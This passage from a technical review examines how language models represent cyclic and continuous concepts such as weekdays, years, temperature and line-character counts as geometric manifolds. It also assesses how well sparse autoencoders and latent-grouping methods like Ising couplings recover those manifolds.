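GPT-2 does no better than guessing, although its SAE contains the circles. All the causal evidence therefore comes from the other two models, and only Mistral has both an SAE cluster and a causal test. No experiment tested the year circle.

The test looks at the token that names the starting day. Engels and colleagues took the top five principal components of the activations there and fitted a circular probe, a linear map from those five numbers to two, which places each day at its position on a unit circle. With $W$ for the principal directions, $x_j$ for the activation on prompt $j$ and $c(\alpha_j)$ for the correct point on the circle, the probe is

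$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_j \|P' W x_j - c(\alpha_j)\|^2$$

They then replaced the activation with one whose circular coordinates match a different day and whose remaining part is the average over all prompts. Averaging the remaining part prevents the model from recovering the original day from it. If the model uses the circle to determine the day, its answer should change to match the new day. They measured this by subtracting the model's score (logit) for the new answer from its score for the original answer, so a more negative number means a more successful intervention. They paired each prompt with every other possible starting day or month, for 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions.

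In the early layers, changing the two circular coordinates worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector, and usually better than replacing all five principal components. The effect fades at about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the end of the prompt.

Engels and colleagues also moved the coordinates to points the model would not normally produce, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. At layer 5 of Mistral, the top answer depended mainly on the angle. This supports the view that the model reads the day from the plane as a whole. But the model has to answer with one of seven names, so the test cannot show whether it treats intermediate angles as intermediate times.

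The plane for these tests came from a probe fitted to the answers, so Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in the plane found by clustering the SAE latents at layer 8 of Mistral. They fitted the circle only within that plane.

| Source of the probe | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Plane from the SAE cluster at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

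At layer 8, the SAE plane does slightly worse than the directly fitted probe, but when both are moved to layer 6, only the SAE plane still works. Engels and colleagues call this intriguing evidence that SAEs may find truer, or at least more robust, features. The amount of training data may also explain the difference. The probe learned its directions from the 49 weekday prompts, and some of those directions may be specific to layer 8, whereas the SAE learned from over a billion tokens of varied text. Either way, grouping the latents over which the SAE had split the circle recovered a plane that the model uses.

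This evidence concerns how the model stores the starting day. Engels and colleagues claimed more broadly that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Mistral they also found a circle for the answer at the last token of the prompt, which they could see only after removing the parts of the activation that depend separately on the starting day and the duration. Those parts explained 81.9 per cent of the variance at layer 25, and adding a circle for the answer raised this to 91.2 per cent. They suggested that the model might compute the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do.

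A closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, does not seem to work that way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the circular probing on it and found the circle at the token for the starting day or month. At the end of the prompt, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, but the model had already combined its two inputs at layer 18. To find the month six months after August, it seems to treat August as 8, add six to get 14, and only then convert 14 into February.

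To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activation that holds the sum in "6+8=" into unrelated month prompts, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. They traced the addition to 28 neurons at layer 18. The model reuses these neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and they work with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

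The two studies are compatible if the circle is a storage format. Llama reads the starting month from a circle, adds in a different representation, and arranges the answer in a circle again near the output. On that account, the circle matters, as the patching experiments showed, but the model does not do the arithmetic by rotating around it. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral, so the trigonometric account could still hold there.

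### Seven points or a continuous ring

In the plots from both models, the days form tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that nothing lies between adjacent days. To test whether the spaces between the clusters mean anything, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the bare day names. The early version of each day lay nearer the previous day and the late version nearer the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously, though they judged the shifts from a plot and did not measure their size.

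Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured how the time of day shifts weekdays within the weekday plane, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. With explicit clock times ("It was {time} on {day}"), the shifts go in the direction that Engels and colleagues reported, but they never exceed 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", move the days by similar amounts. 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lies outside the weekday plane.

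The predicted hour also doesn't seem to depend on the circle. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day halfway towards its neighbour along the ring. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early", which lies outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

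They also looked for other meanings in the gaps. When a sentence is uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", its activation stays close to the line from the centre to one of the two days and moves inwards as the uncertainty grows, rather than moving around the ring towards a midpoint. The pattern is clear for days two or three apart, but for neighbouring days the two lines are too close together to separate the groups cleanly. In ordinary web text the points for one day are widely scattered, mostly because the context shifts all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

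Another test measured how much a small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Models tend to be less sensitive around activations they normally produce. For small steps along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral was 6.7 times as sensitive. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the ratio was only 1.3. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet understand what causes these low-sensitivity regions, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on clock times.

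These results favour treating the days as seven separate states, so one latent per day is a reasonable description. Such latents also fit the sentences that express doubt, because moving inwards along the line for Monday is the same as lowering the activation of a Monday latent. However, seven such latents would leave out the order of the days, and the patching experiments used the plane in which that order appears.

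Engels and colleagues found words such as "weekend" and "winter" between the days and months on Mistral's circles. These words are the best remaining candidates for meaning in the gaps. Gupta and colleagues tested only the seven day names, so their results do not cover them. But each word has a fixed position, so these words may only add more points to the circles without filling in the arcs.

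## How language model manifolds are spread over latents

Engels and colleagues searched for circles among SAE latents, so they could find only shapes that an SAE had already split into similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead started with concepts whose values they could list in advance. They located the shape that each concept traces in Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how many latents different SAEs need to rebuild it.

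### Reference manifolds in Llama

For each concept, the researchers wrote prompts that varied its value and recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token. They then used principal components to find the shape.

| Concept | Prompt | Number of prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | "It's {time} on {day}" | 420 | Circle |
| Year | "The date is {year}" | 199 | Helix |
| Age | "They are {age} years old." | 99 | Line |
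| Colour | "The hex code {code} is for the color" | About 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Temperature | "Today it's {number} degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | Line |

On the colour bowl, hue varies around the rim and lightness is the other dimension. "Line" probably means the values are ordered between two ends, since such a curve can still bend. The full set also includes geographical coordinates, formality, sentence length and political bias.

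Bhalla and colleagues tested whether these shapes affect the model's output by moving activations along them. For temperature, they grouped the prompts into bands, averaged the activations in each band to get a centroid, and marked several points on the straight line from each centroid to the next. They then shifted the activation of one mid-range prompt by each point's offset from the overall mean and had the model continue after "which is". The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and predictably along the path.

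Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a model's output probabilities are a continuous function of its activations. The predictable change in the words is more important. For weekdays, the prompt was "What day is it?", so a path from Wednesday to Thursday could only replace one name with the other. That result is equally consistent with a continuous ring and with seven separate states, and Gupta and colleagues described the weekdays in the same model as separate states.

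### Rebuilding a manifold from a few latents

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs (standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection. Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of entries in the activation vector. The target L0 was 64, 128 or 256, except for the L1 SAEs, which had a penalty weight $\lambda$ instead.

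The analysis included only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in held-out activations. Of the 25 SAEs listed, 16 passed, including at least two of each design. The other nine fell short of the threshold by less than one percentage point. The larger L1 SAE with the heaviest penalty explained 96.1 per cent of the variance, the highest figure in the list, although a heavier penalty normally makes reconstruction worse. Without its L0, it is impossible to tell whether that SAE is sparse.

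The main metric is the restricted $R^2$ from the planted benchmark, which measures how well a few chosen latents rebuild a manifold. Averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, it kept rising until the number of latents was well above the dimension of the subspace, then levelled off. Under capture, it would have reached its ceiling when the number of latents equalled that dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude from this that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

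The result rules out capture in its strict form, at least on average, but the extra latents may have other sources. The score penalises a signed basis, because the procedure tends to miss latents that point in opposite directions. The weekday prompts may also add to the count because they vary the time, which Gupta and colleagues found Llama represents almost entirely outside the weekday plane. If the score includes that variation, some of the extra latents describe the time.

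### Year latents and weekday regions

Tuning curves, which plot a latent's activation against the value of the concept, give better evidence for tiling. Bhalla and colleagues plotted them for the ten most relevant latents of each SAE on the year manifold. Each curve rises and falls smoothly over a limited range, and neighbouring curves overlap. When the researchers rebuilt a manifold from a growing number of latents, the reconstruction approached the true shape in nearly straight pieces, with each latent adding a local stretch.

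In most of the SAEs, some year latents respond to the last digit of the year, so they fire once every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. With this split, 30 latents (ten for the digits and twenty for the decades) could identify any of 200 years, whereas one latent per year would take 200.

A latent that fires every ten years covers several separate patches of the manifold, so it is not a tile in the usual sense. The manifold's shape could still explain this pattern, because if the helix makes one turn per decade, a latent that points towards one side of it will fire once per turn.

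A simpler possibility is that a latent that fires on 1977, 1987 and 1997 is responding to the token "7" rather than to the year. Llama 3's tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the activations come from the last token. Running the same latents on other numbers that end in 7 would distinguish the two explanations.

For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space of the top three principal components, ran each point through an SAE, and coloured it by its most active latent. Every SAE design produced regions that belong to particular days, but TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, while L1 SAEs separated them with flat boundaries.

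The training rules account for this difference. A TopK encoder without offsets ranks the latents in the same order at every intensity, so the regions are wedges that open out from the centre. In an L1 SAE, a latent switches on when the input passes a fixed threshold along one direction, so its region has a flat border. The shape of a weekday region therefore depends on the SAE as well as on Llama.

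Also, most of the points sampled for the maps are not activations that Llama produces. Each point shows only its strongest latent, so a map looks like a clean partition even when five other latents are active there. The maps show that latents respond most strongly to particular days, but they cannot distinguish shattering from dilution.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a tidier case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line, although its input tokens don't come with their lengths. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability.

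Their dictionary was a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several layers of a model with one shared set of latents, in this case 10 million. The researchers averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten latents whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and at most positions two or three of the ten are active.

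Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a single twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variance. The manifold is therefore one-dimensional, and its subspace is six-dimensional. A reconstruction from the ten latents follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

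The curve takes six dimensions because the model needs to tell neighbouring counts apart. Placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require very long vectors at one end, while giving each count its own dimension would waste dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve rippling through a few dimensions is the best compromise. They credit Olah with predicting such ripples in a 2023 note he wrote with Joshua Batson.

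Haiku uses this subspace to predict line breaks. When the researchers removed it, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count, only within the six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line.

Using ten latents for six dimensions is slight fragmentation and far from dilution, since a signed basis, with two latents per dimension, would need twelve. However, Gurnee and colleagues chose the ten for their clear profiles, so the full number is probably higher. In an appendix, they show three latents that all fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One does so at every line width, another responds more to wide lines, and the third responds more to lines that are nearly full.

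Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same object, but the curve gives a simpler explanation of what the model does next. To detect the end of a line, certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) compare the current count with the line width. Each head rotates the count curve so that every count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the match is strongest when the line is almost full. Described with latents, the same step is a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents. The researchers call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

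The researchers still consider latents a reasonable place to start. They first tried to study the task without them, by training probes and patching activations, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They could plot the curve only after the latents led them to the character count. The geometric description also needs a variable that people can name and measure, which is easy for a character count but difficult for most concepts.

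Both groups compare these latents to place cells, and Gurnee and colleagues add that the widening ranges resemble how brains represent numbers. Work on the hippocampus suggests that such tiling might come from training for sparsity. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) trained autoencoders on images from simulated environments. Autoencoders trained only to reconstruct the images had many units that fired almost everywhere. When a sparsity term was added, most units fired in one or two places, and they covered the space of images with little overlap. A linear decoder could recover position equally well from both kinds of autoencoder. If SAEs behave similarly, a tiled dictionary is evidence about the sparsity rule, not about whether the language model divides the manifold into pieces.

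### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains three known problems with SAEs. Dictionaries differ between training runs, steering a model with a single latent often works poorly, and automatic labels for latents can mislead. They make this argument in their introduction and run no experiments on any of the three problems.

One proposed explanation for why SAEs with different starting weights learn different latents is that a manifold has many equally good bases and tilings. In the most detailed study of this problem, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. All the SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. A latent "recurs" in another run if that run has a latent whose decoder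 direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent. They repeated the measurement for other SAE designs.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
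| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Individual unstable latents do not recur across runs, but the space they span does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accurately described the unstable latents of other runs. They interpret the latents from different runs as different choices of basis within a shared region, which is close to what Bhalla and colleagues propose.

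A synthetic test shows that SAEs can find similar subspaces across runs without finding the same latents. The test used a 32-dimensional space with 80 ordinary features and another 20 that all lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the features in the plane recurred across runs only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the subspace far better than chance.

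In GPT-2 the shared region has many more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions use, is 59 to 65 per cent of the dimension of the activation space, or about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. The figure for stable latents is about 80 per cent, but there are over five times as many of them, and a larger set of directions has a higher effective rank even if the directions are random. The unstable region could be made of many small manifolds, but these measurements don't show that it is.

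The comparison between designs also fits poorly with the tiling explanation. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that an L1 penalty draws spare latents into a feature's subspace, and L1 SAEs tiled circles in the planted experiments. If tiling were the main cause of unstable dictionaries, L1 SAEs should be among the least stable, yet they have almost no unstable latents.

The matching rule may hide some of the effect. Suppose two runs each place latents evenly around the same circle, but one ring is rotated relative to the other. With seven latents per ring, no latent is more than 25.7 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.90. With four, the largest possible angle is 45 degrees, a cosine of 0.707. Both cosines pass the matching test, so Gerasimov and colleagues would count a ring as stable even if its rotation varied freely between runs. The latents in their synthetic plane therefore cannot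 have formed an even ring of four or more, because they would have recurred every time. However, a stricter threshold lowered the stable share for every design they compared and left L1 the most stable, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

A better explanation may be that instability depends on how much freedom the training rule leaves. If the weekdays are seven tight clusters, the solution with the lowest L1 penalty is one latent per day, and every run should converge to it. A TopK SAE with more active latents than it needs can use a different set of directions in the same plane without increasing its loss. This fits the table, where the unstable share of TopK latents doubles as L0 rises from 32 to 80, and the planted benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, where dilution appeared at high $k$.

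The unstable latents do not look like parts of concept manifolds. Latents for weekdays, colours or temperatures should have recognisable meanings and some effect on the output. Unstable latents fire on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and automatic descriptions of them mention substrings in 38.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable ones. Removing them damages reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. But Gerasimov and colleagues did not look at any concept of this kind, such as weekdays or colours, and they caution that their results do not show that every unstable latent arises from a choice of basis.

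Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. The share of latents with a strict match in the reference was 2 per cent with 5 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million, even though reconstruction at 50 million was already close to the reference. But more data helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

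Gurnee and colleagues trained crosscoders of three sizes and found that the latents for the count manifold covered very similar ranges in each. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes the arrangement. A continuous circle has no such starting point, so tilings of circles might vary more. The crosscoders differed in size, not random seed, so their similarity is only indirect evidence about how much tilings vary between training runs.

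Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their decoder directions matched poorly, while their activations on the points of a given manifold matched well. They conclude that SAEs share the manifold's geometry but not individual latents. Some of that agreement is guaranteed, because any SAE that reconstructs a manifold accurately must preserve its shape.

Seed studies show that different runs can learn different directions in a shared subspace, and a synthetic plane reproduces the effect. It is still a conjecture that this happens to concept manifolds in language models and accounts for much of the instability between runs.

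### Steering with one latent

Researchers often try to steer a model by increasing the activation of one latent. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if the latent covers only a patch of a curved manifold, increasing it pushes the model's activations off the manifold instead of along it.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one latent for each day of the week, arranged in a circle. The activation is at Monday, and a researcher adds the Thursday latent at its normal strength of 1. Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, so the two vectors mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length 0.45 that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. To move the activation exactly to Thursday, the researcher has to change two latents together, removing Monday's contribution and adding Thursday's.

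Steering can still work when the vector leaves the circle. At a strength of 2, the same addition gives a vector of length 1.18 whose nearest day is Thursday. When Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral, its top answer depended mainly on the angle and not on the distance from the centre. The overshoot would matter little in a model that responds this way.

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama between centroids in the space of principal components, and Gurnee and colleagues changed all six dimensions of the character count at once. Both interventions changed the output as expected, so moving along a manifold works, but neither shows that steering with a single latent works less well. A direct test would steer the same concept with one latent and then with its whole group, using changes of equal size.

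Steering with a single latent may also work badly for reasons unrelated to curvature. When a latent for "short" has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction, increasing it changes both features at once, even if each feature is a straight line.

### Labels for one latent at a time

Researchers usually label a latent by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a description. They then test whether the description predicts which other texts activate the latent. Bhalla and colleagues argue that labelling the pieces of a manifold separately will miss its meaning or even suggest a false one.

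*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two latents on the temperature manifold. One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and fires at one end, while the other has a label about extreme heat and fires at the opposite end. Each label is accurate for its own latent, but neither describes the temperature scale that connects them. If the temperature curve is close to straight, a compact description would also contain a cold latent and a heat latent, because latent activations cannot be negative and a line through zero needs one latent for each direction.

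The researchers who studied Claude came closer to the stronger claim. Before they tested the count latents on text with controlled line widths, they had dozens of latents that seemed vaguely about line breaks, and they could not tell how these differed by reading the top examples. Labels written by a person at that stage would have missed the character count. This is one case, and the examples were read by people, not by an automatic labelling system.

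The standard test of a label would not catch the problem, because it checks only whether a description predicts when one latent fires. The label "cold weather" can score highly whether or not its latent belongs to a temperature scale. In general, high scores are only weak evidence that a label is right. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, and automatic labels for those latents could still score well. Labels can therefore mislead even without a manifold, and we don't know how many misleading labels are due to tiling.

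## Grouping latents after training

To label a whole temperature scale, a researcher has to know which latents lie on it, but a flat SAE does not record this. Its dictionary is an unordered list, and training does not reward latents for working as a set. The number and sizes of the groups are also unknown. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs to compare.

Grouping methods compare latents by their decoder directions or by when they fire. Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents may fire in related ways because they lie on the same manifold or because they represent separate concepts that often appear in the same sentence, such as "Monday" and "meeting". Latents that fire on almost every input also complicate grouping, because they fire alongside every other latent.

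### Five ways to compare two latents

Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures of similarity between latents. The first is the cosine similarity of decoder directions, the measure used in the search for calendar circles. The other four use activations. Conditional co-activation is the probability that one latent fires when the other does. Correlation compares the sizes of the two activations across inputs. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two latents fire together to how often they would do so by chance. The Ising coupling comes from a statistical model of all the latents at once.

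These measures can give different results for weekdays. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a weekday and all seven days are equally common. The table compares two perpendicular latents that capture the circle, two of seven latents that shatter it, and two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 1,000.

| Measure | Captured | Shattered | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0 | −0.90 to 0.62 | about 0 |
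| Conditional co-activation | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Correlation of activations | 0.67 | −0.0001 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 10 bits | minus infinity | 0 |
| Ising coupling | positive | negative | 0 |

Grouping latents by cosine similarity fails in both cases. The two latents in the captured pair are perpendicular, so they look unrelated. In the shattered week, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, but days three steps apart have a cosine of −0.90. The average over all 21 pairs is −1/6, which is lower than the cosine expected for two latents picked at random.

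Conditional co-activation and correlation identify the captured pair but barely distinguish the shattered pair from the unrelated one. Pointwise mutual information and the Ising coupling can distinguish them in principle, but only with a lot of text. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 7,000 would fire together, on average, only once in 49 million tokens. If Monday and Thursday latents never fire together, that therefore means little until the researcher has checked several hundred million tokens.

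Bhalla and colleagues tested all five measures on every pair of latents drawn from the top three for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). A good measure would give high values to the 9 pairs within a manifold and low values to the 27 pairs between manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most cleanly, while cosine similarity and correlation did not separate them.

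The test was very small, with only nine latents. Conditional co-activation cannot detect shattering, where a manifold's latents exclude one another, so its success suggests that the latents within each manifold often fired together. That fits the diagnosis of dilution, but it means the test provides little evidence about shattered manifolds.

The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers used the greedy procedure behind their restricted $R^2$, it would have favoured directions that differ from those already chosen. For a week split evenly into one latent per day, it would pick a second latent two days away from the first, with a cosine of −0.22 between them.

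### The Ising model

Physicists devised the Ising model to describe magnets, and neuroscientists later used it to describe which neurons fire together. To apply it to an SAE, Bhalla and colleagues discard the sizes of the activations and record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$). The model then gives every pattern of on and off latents a probability:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

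The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. A latent that fires on nearly every token gets a large field, which explains why it fires alongside whatever other latents are active, without strong couplings. Given the states of all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to have the same state, negative if they tend to have opposite states, and zero exactly when they are independent.

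This conditioning is the main advantage over measures computed on one pair of latents at a time. Latents for "Monday" and "9 a.m." may often fire together only because both terms appear in messages about meetings. If a third latent represents meetings, it can account for this, and the direct coupling between the other two shrinks towards zero. The coupling remains if no latent in the dictionary represents the shared cause.

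Conditioning can also make shattering easier to detect. Suppose the SAE has a general weekday latent and one latent for each day. If two day latents fired independently whenever the general latent was on, they would fire together on one weekday token in 49, or about one token in 49,000 overall. The model can therefore use about a thousandth of the text that a simple pairwise count would need to detect that they exclude each other.

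### Fitting the couplings and finding communities

Turning the formula into actual probabilities requires a sum over every possible pattern, which is $2^{512}$ patterns for the 512 latents of the planted benchmark. The researchers avoid this sum by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from all the others:

$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij} s_j)\big)}$$

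This amounts to fitting one logistic regression per latent, constrained so that $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$. A penalty keeps the couplings small. Its strength is chosen by a criterion that balances fit against the number of non-zero couplings.

The Louvain algorithm then divides the latents into groups. It starts with each latent on its own and moves latents between groups as long as this concentrates more of the coupling strength inside groups than chance would. The algorithm determines the number of groups, whereas the search for calendar circles in GPT-2 fixed it at 1,000. It uses the absolute values of the couplings, so a group can include latents that always exclude one another as well as latents that fire together.

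Finally, the researchers check whether a few principal components account for most of the variation in the activations of each community's latents. A sharp drop in variance after the first few components suggests a low-dimensional shape. However, a perfectly shattered week, in which each day activates one of seven latents, would fail this check because its activations have six equally large components. The plane appears only after multiplying the activations by the decoder directions.

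TopK SAEs pose another problem. If exactly $k$ latents are active on every input, the sum of the products $s_i s_j$ is the same for every allowed pattern, so adding the same number to every coupling leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data then determine the couplings only relative to one another, and the sign of any particular coupling depends partly on the penalty. Bhalla and colleagues cite the fixed count as a reason to reject a Gaussian model, but it is a problem for the Ising model too. BatchTopK, which they used for the search in Llama, reduces the problem by letting the count vary between tokens.

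### What the signs indicate

The signs of the couplings within a group should show how the SAE represents the manifold. Two latents that capture the weekday circle have a positive coupling, seven latents that shatter it have negative couplings, and a diluted group has both positive and negative couplings.

Bhalla and colleagues turn this into a score called signed cohesion. For a group $G$ of latents, it is the average sign of the couplings:

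$$\rho(G) = \frac{2}{|G|(|G|-1)} \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab})$$

A score near 1 indicates capture if the group has about as many latents as the subspace has dimensions. If the group is much larger, a score near −1 indicates shattering and a score near 0 indicates dilution. The exact thresholds remain open.

The score can depend on the text. Suppose there are seven latents, and each fires on its own day and the two neighbouring days. On prompts that all name a weekday, 7 of the 21 pairs fire together more often than chance and 14 less often. Scoring these pairs +1 and −1 gives an average of −1/3. In ordinary text, where most tokens name no day, latents that share even one day fire together far more often than chance, so the counts reverse and the average is +1/3. Ising couplings could differ from these pairwise counts because they take the other latents into account. A strong fitting penalty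 can also make any large group look diluted, because it can set couplings to exactly zero, and those add nothing to the sum.

The researchers added the check on principal components because diluted groups do not form well-defined communities. They describe the Llama SAEs as diluted, so the method is least reliable on the kind of SAE where grouping is most necessary.

### Results on planted data and in Llama

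On the planted benchmark of 48 manifolds, the Ising groups best matched the true groups when $k$ was about 8 to 16. The blocks in the coupling matrix were weak at lower $k$, and the blocks for single manifolds broke into pieces at higher $k$. Decoding each recovered group separately reproduced the shapes of all eight manifold types, including the tori and Möbius strips. But no two manifolds tended to appear together, because the benchmark picked the manifolds in each input at random, so it did not test whether the Ising model can distinguish latents that share a manifold from latents that share only a topic.

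Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 latents and a target L0 of 64. The method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They offer this as evidence that the method can suggest hypotheses, but testing whether Llama uses that scale would require steering experiments. They do not list weekdays among the recovered manifolds, although the week was one of the three concepts in the comparison of measures.

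Bhalla and colleagues compared three ways to plot the shape of a known group of latents, using the weekday and colour manifolds. They plotted the latents' activations, the vectors reconstructed from those activations, and Llama's original activations projected onto the span of the group's decoder directions. The projection came closest to the true shape. It uses the SAE only to choose a subspace, so it avoids errors in how the encoder divides the manifold among latents. This suggests that a group can be useful even when its latents fire in a disorderly way.

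The researchers warn that recovery after training is possible but unreliable, calling it "a workaround, not a solution". They are mainly concerned about latents that respond to several concepts. A latent that fires on any number ending in 7 could belong to the manifolds for years, ages and temperatures, but Louvain puts each latent in only one community. The latent's couplings could also cause Louvain to merge two manifolds into one group. Goodfire, where much of this work took place, writes that it does not consider regrouping SAE latents the most efficient approach. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it is developing replacement architectures, but the warning about shared latents does not depend on Goodfire's view.

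### Why cosine clustering found the calendar

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by clustering latents on cosine similarity alone, even though this measure failed the nine-latent test. The two results are compatible because the test checked whether all the latents on a manifold resemble one another, while clustering needs only a chain of similar neighbours. Monday and Thursday latents point in nearly opposite directions, but Tuesday and Wednesday latents connect them. The test used only three latents per manifold, so it could easily have left out the latents that connect the others.

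The cone shape that Engels and colleagues described also helps clustering. If seven latents, one for each day, lie evenly around a cone whose sides are 45 degrees from its axis, they all share a component along the axis. Neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.81, days two apart 0.39, and days three apart 0.05. None of these is negative, so a clustering method is unlikely to split the week.

Cosine clustering can miss circles that the SAE has not split finely. It can also group latents for the wrong reason, for example when feature absorption tilts the "short" latent towards the "starts with S" direction. A fair comparison would run cosine similarity and Ising couplings through the same clustering step on the same SAE, then count how many known manifolds each recovers. The existing evidence supports using both, since cosine similarity can find chains of neighbouring latents that rarely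 fire together, and couplings can find perpendicular latents that always do.

### Co-occurrence in tokens and documents

Simpler methods group latents by co-occurrence, without fitting a model of the whole dictionary. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom linked latents that fire on the same token in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

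Most latents ended up alone, but some groups were meaningful, including one for the days of the week in GPT-2. One group in Gemma contained a "some of" latent and an "all of" latent. Both fired on phrases in between, and as the "some of" latent weakened relative to the "all of" latent, the text moved from "many of" towards "almost all of". This is close to capture, because the ratio between the two latents tracked where a phrase fell on the scale.

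The groups became smaller and rarer as the SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 latents. Clarke and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggested that latents in large SAEs can be interpreted on their own. But tiling could also explain it. A larger dictionary divides a manifold into finer pieces, so its latents overlap less. If they never fire together, every pair has a Jaccard similarity of zero, and the links between them disappear even though the manifold is still there. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that latents will fire together less often.

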